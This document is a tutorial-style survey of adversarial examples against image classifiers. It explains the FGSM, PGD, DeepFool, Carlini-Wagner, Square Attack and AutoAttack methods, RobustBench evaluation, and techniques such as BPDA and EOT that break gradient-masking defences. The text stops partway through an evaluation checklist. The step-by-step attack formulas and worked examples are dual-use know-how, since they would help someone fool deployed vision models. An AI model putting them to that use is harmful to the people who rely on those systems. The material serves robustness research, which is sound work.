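# Defences against adversarial examples: supervised adversarial training, unsupervised defences and defences that use no adversarial examples

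## Adversarial examples and three ways to defend against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the change is usually too small for a person to notice, but it can make the model label a photograph of a dog as a cat. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% of the images correctly after heavy random noise was added, but none after much smaller changes chosen to mislead it. The same altered images also tended to fool other networks, including ones with a different design or different training images.

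Researchers have proposed defences ever since, and other researchers have broken most of them. Adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples, has withstood attacks best in tests, but according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) it scales poorly with model size and reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The same paper finds no defence that satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

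### What an attacker changes and what a test measures

An image classifier is a function with adjustable weights θ. It takes an image x, a list of numbers giving the brightness of each colour at each pixel (scaled here from 0 to 1), and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the predicted class. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the scores fit the true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. A probability of 0.9 for the right class gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3.

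Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gradient has one entry for each number in the image, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. The attacker makes the model more wrong by slightly increasing the numbers with positive entries and decreasing those with negative entries. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes both gradients, so an attacker who has the model needs no special tools.

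Without some limit, the attacker could swap the dog for a cat. Tests therefore set a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation budget ε, which is the largest size allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker can change every number at once by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is shared across the whole image. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the attacker could use it all on one number, moving it by half its range, or spread it evenly and move every number by about 2.3 steps.

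Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy would ideally be the share of images for which no permitted change produces a wrong answer, but computing that exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). In practice, researchers run a named attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The standard choices are projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps, and AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because it counts only images for which there is a proof, or a high-confidence statistical guarantee, that no permitted change makes the model's answer wrong.

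The result also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the target model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its guide to attacks on machine learning that recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, even when the model returns only a label.

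Defences are nonetheless usually tested with white-box access, because it comes closest to the worst case. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) points out that such access is often unrealistic. Companies guard their model weights and can limit queries, so an attacker would most likely use a substitute model. But this secrecy depends on the deployment rather than the model, and it can fail. A model that resists white-box attacks also resists an attacker who has stolen the weights.

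### Why small changes add up

The simplest explanation for why a change nobody can see matters so much involves only a linear score. Such a score multiplies each number in the image by a weight and adds up the results.

Take an image from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection. It has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so 3,072 numbers. Let every weight be +0.01 or −0.01, and let the ℓ∞ budget be 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker raises each number that has a positive weight and lowers each number that has a negative one, always by the full budget. Every one of the 3,072 changes now pushes the score the same way:

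3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each change and keep the size the same. Most of the pushes cancel. The average effect is zero, and the standard deviation is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

Both sums ignore pixels too close to black or white to move the full distance. If the classifier answers "dog" whenever the score is above zero, and a photograph scores 0.5, the attacker can easily flip the answer, whereas random noise would have to change the score by about 29 standard deviations.

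The two effects differ by a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs, which is 55 here and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker can therefore have a larger effect on more detailed images at the same ε. The effect also depends on the norm. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the worst change moves the same CIFAR-10 score by only 0.28.

This is the argument that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put forward in general form. With n weights of average size m, the worst change moves the score by εmn, which grows with n while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. They checked it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on adversarial ones with ε = 0.25. (That budget is large, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read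 them.)

For deep networks, they replaced the sign of each weight with the sign of the input gradient and took a single step. One network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting MNIST images. When they trained the same kind of network on such examples, with the correct labels, the error fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped. The two versions they tried left error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, as the calculation above predicts, since random noise rarely points near the worst direction. The defence is weaker than the 17.9% suggests, because that figure comes from a one-step attack and attacks that take several steps later defeated models trained this way.

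Many deep networks are piecewise linear, which means they behave exactly like a linear score within a small enough region, but the weights change from one region to the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the step from an image to its one-step adversarial version crosses many such regions, and that region boundaries are denser along this step than along random directions. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the image. The linear argument is still a good reason to expect adversarial examples in any model with thousands of inputs, but it is at best an approximate account of what happens inside a particular deep network.

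### Datasets and budgets

Most published results come from three collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in 10 classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, and models usually receive them at 224 by 224 pixels.

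The budgets are conventions. Croce and colleagues adopted them for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, reasoning that a change within the budget should not change the true label. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged the results of the leaderboard's adversarially trained models for four pairs of dataset and budget.

| Dataset | Budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
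|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

These averages mix models from 2018 to 2024, so the best models score well above them. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 reaches 75.3% robust accuracy with 93.6% clean accuracy. The rows are also hard to compare with each other. ImageNet looks easier than CIFAR-100 partly because its perturbation budget is half the size.

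*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because simple detectors pick out AutoAttack's images almost perfectly, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. This finding is useful but limited as evidence about safety, because AutoAttack does not try to evade detectors. Attackers who do try have often succeeded, and NIST cites work that bypassed ten detection methods. Another limitation seems more serious to me: a real attacker need not keep changes within any norm limit. Croce and colleagues concede that robustness to small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes is necessary but not sufficient. A model that passes at 8/255 may still fail when someone rotates the image or shifts its colours.

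### Three families of defence

The resources needed to build a defence depend largely on whether its training runs an attack, and on whether that attack and the training loss require the true label of every image.

Supervised adversarial training needs both labels and adversarial examples. At each step, an attack alters the current batch of images to raise the loss against their true labels, and training then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Bai, Luo and colleagues, in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, write this as a min-max problem, in which the attack maximises the loss in the inner problem and training minimises it in the outer one. Each altered image keeps its original label, which is safe only while the perturbation limit ε is too small to change what the picture shows.

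An unsupervised defence also makes or learns from adversarial examples, but trains without true labels for some or all of its images. A defence without adversarial examples never runs an attack during training, and usually uses labels in the ordinary way. It makes the model stable by other methods, such as limiting how fast the output can change, adding random noise, or purification, which processes the input to remove a possible perturbation before the model classifies it. Researchers still have to attack the finished model to measure its robust accuracy, unless it has a certificate.

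| Family | True labels | Adversarial examples in training | Extra images | Work at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | For every training image | Yes, new ones at each step | Optional | One ordinary pass through the model |
| Unsupervised defence | For some images, or only for a final classifier | Yes | Often a large unlabelled set | Usually one pass; more if a purifier runs first |
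| Defence without adversarial examples | Usually for every training image | None | Usually none, though a purifier may need its own | From one pass to many noisy copies or a run of denoising steps |

The borders are not sharp, and "unsupervised" is the loosest word in the table. It covers at least three practices.

Sometimes "unsupervised" means that the attack uses no labels. The attacker alters the image to push the model's output or internal features away from those for the clean image. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used such an attack to train a purifier on 25,000 unlabelled photographs. Training took 28 hours on 4 graphics processors, against 52 hours on 128 for a large adversarially trained ImageNet model. The comparison leaves out training the classifier that receives the purified images, which did require labels. A supervised method can also use a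 label-free attack. TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, uses the true label for the clean image, but for the altered image it only penalises changes in the prediction.

Other work adds unlabelled images to the training data and uses a model to generate pseudo-labels for them. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac et al., 2019) started from 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added unlabelled ones. This raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points, more than 95% of the gain that the same number of labelled images would have brought. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) takes a similar approach. These methods are more accurately called "semi-supervised" than "unsupervised", because they still need the labelled images.

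The remaining practice is to pre-train a network without labels, using adversarial examples generated during training, and then fine-tune it on labelled images to get a classifier. Only the pre-training is unsupervised, and the fine-tuning may itself be full supervised adversarial training.

The term is also used in a way that has little to do with defence. In *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2021) define an unsupervised adversarial example as one that is dissimilar to the original but has a loss no higher than the original's. This is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning. They use such examples to improve tasks like image reconstruction.

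The category of defences that use no adversarial examples also has unclear boundaries. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, list a method called "deep defense" under gradient regularisation, among changes to the model. But deep defense builds its penalty term from adversarial perturbations, so it belongs with adversarial training if the test is whether training runs an attack.

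Surveys group defences in other ways, depending on what they compare. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, group them by the stage at which the defender acts, from the choice of architecture to the handling of a single query. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) groups them by whether the model classifies the attacked image correctly, a detector rejects it, or a purifier cleans it. Fenaux and colleagues first separate defences with a proof from those with only test results. The closest match to a class of defences without adversarial examples is in *SAGE* (2025), a paper on network intrusion detection, which groups changes to training "without explicit inner maximization", meaning with no attack in the training loop. Detectors fit badly into a division by labels and attacks because they refuse to classify a suspect image. According to NIST, recent work shows that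 building a reliable detector is as difficult as building a classifier that gets the image right.

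## The standard attacks used to train and test defences

FGSM, PGD and Square Attack search for the change to an image that raises the model's loss most within a fixed perturbation budget ε. For each image, they either fool the model at that budget or fail. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image, so their result is a distance. Researchers can use these distances to estimate robust accuracy at any ε by counting the correctly classified test images whose distance is larger than ε.

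### Maximising the loss within a budget

The one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the input gradient once and moves every number in the image by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This is the worst possible ℓ∞ change for a linear model, but in a deep network the gradient can change direction as the input changes, and FGSM computes it only once.

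Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted region. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1.

A model with two inputs is enough to show this by hand. Suppose its score is

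s = 2x₁ + 2|x₂ − 0.41| − 1.17

and it answers "dog" when s is positive and "cat" otherwise. The clean input is a dog at (0.60, 0.40), where s = 0.05. The loss rises as s falls, so the attacker moves each input in whichever direction lowers s. With ε = 0.03, x₁ must stay between 0.57 and 0.63, and x₂ between 0.37 and 0.43. The step size is 0.02.

At the start, lowering x₁ lowers the score, and so does raising x₂, because x₂ is below 0.41. The first step therefore moves to (0.58, 0.42), which is inside the permitted region, so the projection changes nothing. Because x₂ is now above 0.41, its gradient has changed sign, and the second step lowers both inputs, to (0.56, 0.40). This puts x₁ 0.04 from its original value, outside the permitted region, so the projection moves it back to 0.57.

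| Point | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | dog |
| PGD, after step 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.01 | dog |
| PGD, step 2 before projection | 0.56 | 0.40 | −0.03 | cat (not permitted) |
| PGD, step 2 after projection | 0.57 | 0.40 | −0.01 | cat |
| FGSM | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.01 | dog |

FGSM fails because it follows the first gradient for the whole distance and overshoots x₂ = 0.41. PGD succeeds, but it also overshoots, though by less. With a fixed step of 0.02, x₂ keeps alternating between 0.42 and 0.40, so PGD never reaches the worst permitted point, (0.57, 0.41), where the score is −0.03.

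The trace began at the clean input to keep the arithmetic short, but PGD normally begins at a random point in the permitted region. A tester can also restart it from several such points and count the image as fooled if any run succeeds. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect of adding steps and restarts. Its adversarially trained MNIST model had 95.6% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3. Accuracy fell to 93.2% under 40 PGD steps from one start, 91.8% under 100 steps, and 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20 starts. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with PGD steps of 2/255, the paper's model had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 PGD steps and 45.8% under 20.

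They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD.

### Finding the smallest change that works

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), starts from a case with an exact answer. If a two-class model has a linear score s(x) = w·x + b, the shortest ℓ2 route to the decision boundary is perpendicular to it:

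r = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

For a deep network, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient of the score at the current point, takes this step, and repeats until the class changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% so that the image does not stop exactly on the boundary. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class and steps towards the nearest boundary.

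On the two-input model, the first step changes the inputs by −0.0125 and +0.0125. The second reaches (0.585, 0.41), where the score is zero, and the extra 2% changes the answer to "cat". The larger of the two inputs' total changes is 0.0153, about half of PGD's budget.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's changes were about a fifth the size of FGSM's on average, and less than a tenth on ImageNet. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, because they measured size in ℓ2 and FGSM is an ℓ∞ attack. DeepFool had a clearer advantage in speed. For one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, while the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50 seconds to find changes of about the same size.

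Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted a more thorough search, in order to test a defence called defensive distillation. Their ℓ2 attack picks a wrong class t and solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), 0 )

where Zᵢ is the model's score for class i before it converts scores into probabilities. The function f is positive while some other class is ahead of t, and zero once t has caught up. The constant c sets the exchange rate between a small change and a wrong answer. If c is too small, the attack leaves the image almost untouched and correctly classified. If it is too large, the attack rushes to the wrong class with a needlessly big change. A binary search finds roughly the smallest c that works.

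Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. The attack ensures this without clipping by writing each value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range. It then searches over w with Adam, a standard optimiser, and can repeat the search from several random starting points. Finally, it rounds the pixels to whole brightness levels and runs a further search to repair the example if rounding has stopped it from working.

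Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, and the best produced changes about a third the size of those produced by the worst, cross-entropy, which earlier attacks had used. The gradient of cross-entropy is tiny near a confidently classified image and grows steeply further away, so no single c suits the whole search. The new attacks succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

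In results tables, "C&W" often means PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss and a fixed budget, as used by Mądry and colleagues and many later papers. Such a column reports accuracy at ε, not minimum distances. Research on true minimum-change attacks continues, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines several of them into an ensemble for testing robustness.

### Searching with the scores alone

All the attacks so far need gradients. Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), needs only the model's score for each class. It tries to shrink the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

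1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting every colour by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and choose a new +ε or −ε for each colour inside it.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if the margin fell, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model gets the image wrong or the queries run out.

The size of the squares follows a fixed schedule. In a run of 10,000 queries, the share of the image that a square covers halves eight times, first after 10 queries and last after 8,000. If that share starts at 5%, the first squares on a CIFAR-10 image are 7 pixels wide and the last are single pixels.

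The attack keeps every pixel value at the edge of its permitted range, unless it reaches black or white first, because successful ℓ∞ changes usually lie there. On ImageNet it needed between a third and a little over half as many queries as the best earlier method of its kind. It is useful for testing defences mainly because it is unaffected by gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples.

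### AutoAttack

Mądry and colleagues' conjecture was nearly right for their own model. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 model from that group and lowered its robust accuracy only from the reported 47.0% to 44.0%. For many other defences, tests based on PGD had been badly wrong. Croce and Hein traced these failures to PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and changed both.

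Their Auto-PGD (APGD) replaces the fixed step size with an adaptive one. It starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted region, and checks progress at set points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since that check and the step size was not halved then. After halving the step, it resumes from the best point found so far. On the two-input model, a halved step of 0.01 would take x₂ from 0.40 to 0.41, the point that ordinary PGD kept missing.

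The trouble with cross-entropy is that it depends on the scale of the scores. Take a model with three classes that gives the true class a score of 8 and the others 6 and 3. Its probability for the true class is 0.88, and the gradient is useful. Multiply every score by 100 and each decision stays the same, but the probability is now so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. The gradient becomes zero and PGD stops moving. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids this by dividing one gap between scores by another:

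DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the true class's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −(8 − 6)/(8 − 3) = −0.4, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. The loss becomes positive once the model is wrong.

One CIFAR-10 defence had 79.7% robust accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy loss, but 41.2% against APGD with a targeted DLR loss. Over 43 models, robust accuracy against APGD averaged 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with DLR. Replacing the best fixed-step PGD with APGD lowered robust accuracy by only one or two points, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size.

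AutoAttack combines APGD under both losses with two existing attacks, Square Attack and Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB). *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB, which looks for the smallest change to an input that alters the predicted class.

| Part | What it looks for | Fixed setting |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | The highest loss within ε | 100 steps, one start |
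| APGD, targeted DLR | The highest loss towards a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| FAB, targeted | The smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | The lowest margin within ε, from scores alone | 5,000 queries |

The 9 target classes are the incorrect classes with the highest scores. If no attack succeeds on an image, the attacks will have used 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries on it, compared with 20 gradient steps in a typical PGD test.

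The user supplies only the model, the images, the norm and ε. All other settings are the same for every model, so whoever proposes a defence cannot weaken the test by choosing a poor step size, even by accident. Using several different attacks makes up for the lack of tuning, because any one of them can fail badly on some models. In the worst cases, APGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy 89 points higher than the strongest attack did, Square Attack 70 points higher and FAB 59 points higher. The largest gap for targeted DLR was under 12 points.

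An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail. To save time, the attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that have survived so far. With 100 test images, the count might go like this:

| Stage | Newly wrong | Still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 10 | 90 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 30 | 60 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 5 | 55 |
| FAB | 1 | 54 |
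| Square Attack | 1 | 53 |

The robust accuracy is 53% of all 100 images, including the 10 that the model got wrong before any attack. Square Attack run alone might have fooled only 22 of the other 90, leaving 68%, but one of those 22 was an image that every other attack had missed. Averaging the four separate results would hide that contribution. With only 100 images, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 on the full CIFAR-10 test set.

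Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 models without random components, and 0.03 points higher for the other. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

### What RobustBench accepts and reports

A fixed set of attacks is reliable only for models that it suits, so RobustBench restricts what it accepts. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier:

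- Models whose gradients with respect to the input are mostly zero, for example because they round the input to a few levels. Gradient attacks cannot start on them, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker.
- Models with random components. Their answers can change from one run to the next, which blurs the meaning of robust accuracy, and the randomness makes gradient estimates noisy.
- Models that solve an optimisation problem for each image they classify. Computing a gradient through that loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

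They argue that defences of these kinds, unless they come with a certificate, often make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. But excluding them biases the leaderboard. Any purifier that adds noise or runs an optimisation is ineligible, however good it is, so the rankings cannot be used to compare such purifiers with adversarial training.

AutoAttack sometimes overestimates robustness, even for eligible models. The leaderboard therefore lists both accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack or any other valid attack. It ranks models by the best known robust accuracy. It also flags models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable and those trained with extra data, which gives a clear advantage.

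| CIFAR-10 model, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with a substitute gradient |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Adversarial examples made on the model it was built from |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | Square Attack with 30 restarts |

These entries, from RobustBench as of April 2026, affect the top of the ranking. MeanSparse ranks first by AutoAttack accuracy but second by best known accuracy, behind an adversarially trained model with 73.71% in both columns. In the standard test of the k-Winners-Take-All model, Square Attack did much better than the gradient-based attacks. This was a warning sign, because it should not happen if the gradients are informative.

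### How weak attacks flatter a defence

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for different attacks on the same models. It tests small modules that plug into a network and suppress or rescale its internal signals. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a common small network, alone and with three of the modules, including the paper's own, A3.

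| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.0% | 57.0% | 49.1% | 47.5% | 44.3% |
| with CIFS | 80.6% | 57.3% | 51.3% | 49.5% | 43.7% |
| with FPCM | 85.5% | 58.1% | 49.9% | 48.2% | 46.1% |
| with A3 | 84.4% | 62.4% | 58.7% | 57.0% | 47.3% |

Every model scores more than 10 points higher under FGSM than under AutoAttack. Weaker attacks also inflate some models' scores more than others, which makes the rankings unreliable. A3 beats the plain network by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack. CIFS scores 2.2 points above the plain network under PGD and slightly below it under AutoAttack. It also beats FPCM under one of these two attacks and loses to it under the other. Running PGD for longer does not fix this, since A3 still leads the plain network by 9.5 points after 100 steps. This is probably because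 all these models were trained against 10-step PGD, so a longer run mostly repeats an attack they have learned to resist.

The errors can be much larger. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 defence from 2019 with a published robust accuracy of 66.9%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 26.9%. APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 69.6%, slightly higher than the published figure, so a better step size alone would not have exposed the error.

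## Checking whether a defence is robust or only hard to attack

A gradient attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because one exists but the gradient does not lead to it. Both failures give the same high robust accuracy. The second is called gradient masking, and *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) notes that it arises easily, on purpose or by accident, when a defence removes the gradients, makes them too small or adds noise to them.

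Telling the two cases apart requires an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described three ways a defence's design can spoil its gradients and developed an attack technique for each.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, and rounding is the simplest cause. Suppose a defence rounds its single input to the nearest tenth and then computes the score

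s = 2 · round(x) − 1.15

The classifier answers "dog" when the score s is positive and "cat" otherwise. An input of 0.57 rounds to 0.6 and scores 0.05, so the answer is "dog". The rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so its gradient at 0.57 is zero and PGD never changes the input. But an input of 0.54, only 0.03 away, rounds to 0.5 and scores −0.15, so the classifier answers "cat".

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids this problem. The attacker runs the real defence to compute the score, but on the backward pass replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Rounding and denoising return something close to their input, so the replacement can be the identity function, whose gradient is 1. In the example, the estimated gradient of the score is then 2 everywhere. With steps of 0.015, the attack moves to 0.555, where the score is still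 0.05, and then to 0.54, where the answer flips.

The approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The replacement should be used only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on both passes, the attack became many times less effective or stopped working, presumably because it was aimed at a different model.

Random gradients come from defences that alter the network or the input at random for each query. A gradient from one random draw describes a version of the model that the attacker may never meet again. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n draws t₁, …, tₙ before each step:

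∇E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks a randomised defence by averaging gradients over random draws. If the n draws are independent, averaging reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so 40 draws reduce it about sixfold. One ImageNet defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers dismissed an attack over many such choices as "computationally impossible", but EOT lowered the model's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten trials.

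Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network repeatedly on each image, for example to reconstruct it. Backpropagation then multiplies many factors together, and a hundred factors of 0.9 give about 0.00003, while a hundred factors of 1.1 give nearly 14,000. Purifiers that denoise an image in many steps can have the same problem. If the loop leaves some set of images unchanged, an attacker can write x = h(z), where h produces only images from that set, and search over z instead. Because the loop doesn't change x, the attacker can leave it out of the gradient calculation. If no suitable h is available, the attacker can use BPDA instead.

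Sometimes a defence is hard to attack only because of numerical rounding. One defence combined several networks using error-correcting codes. Its implementation used a sigmoid to map each network's score to between 0 and 1, then took logarithms. High scores then round to exactly 1 and the gradient disappears, as it does for cross-entropy when a model's scores are scaled up. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) removed the sigmoid and the logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. When they targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, it fell below 5%.

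### Nine defences from 2018

Nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Athalye and colleagues tested these techniques on all nine, keeping to the budget in each paper. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

| Defence | What it does | Attack | Accuracy under attack |
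|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distances from neighbouring ones | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off internal signals at random | EOT | 0% |
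| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | Standard gradient attacks | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples made on an earlier model | Standard gradient attacks | 15% |

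The rows cover different datasets and budgets, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Defense-GAN's 55%, for instance, is on MNIST, and is partly due to its imperfect search for the nearest image that its generator can produce. Some of the images the generator can produce are adversarial, and a perfect search would return them unchanged. The actual search alters them, so the attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

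Athalye and colleagues could not lower the published accuracy figures for the two kinds of adversarial training. But adding another defence to adversarial training could make it worse. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% at ε = 0.031, but BPDA reduced it to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The combined model had trained against a weaker attack, which probably missed the examples that would have been most useful for training.

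### Four checks and how to read them

Many of these failures left signs in the original results. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) collected such signs into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Every item on it would have revealed a flaw in at least one published test. Four of the checks find most of the flaws, and it makes sense to run the quickest ones first.

**1. Accuracy should approach zero as the budget grows.** With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey square, so no model can do better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.2 already makes most images unrecognisable. If accuracy levels off well above zero, the attack is failing. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at 0.5, which is evidence of gradient masking, although the paper took the fall in accuracy up to that point as evidence against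 it. Accuracy should also never rise with the budget, since a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows.

**2. Adding steps to the attack should not help the defender.** If one-step FGSM beats PGD, then PGD has probably got stuck. If doubling the number of steps noticeably lowers accuracy, the shorter attack had not converged and its result is unreliable. Tramèr and colleagues found a clear case of this in a defence that trained several networks to differ in their predictions for the incorrect classes. The defence's paper reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, using attacks of only 10 steps.

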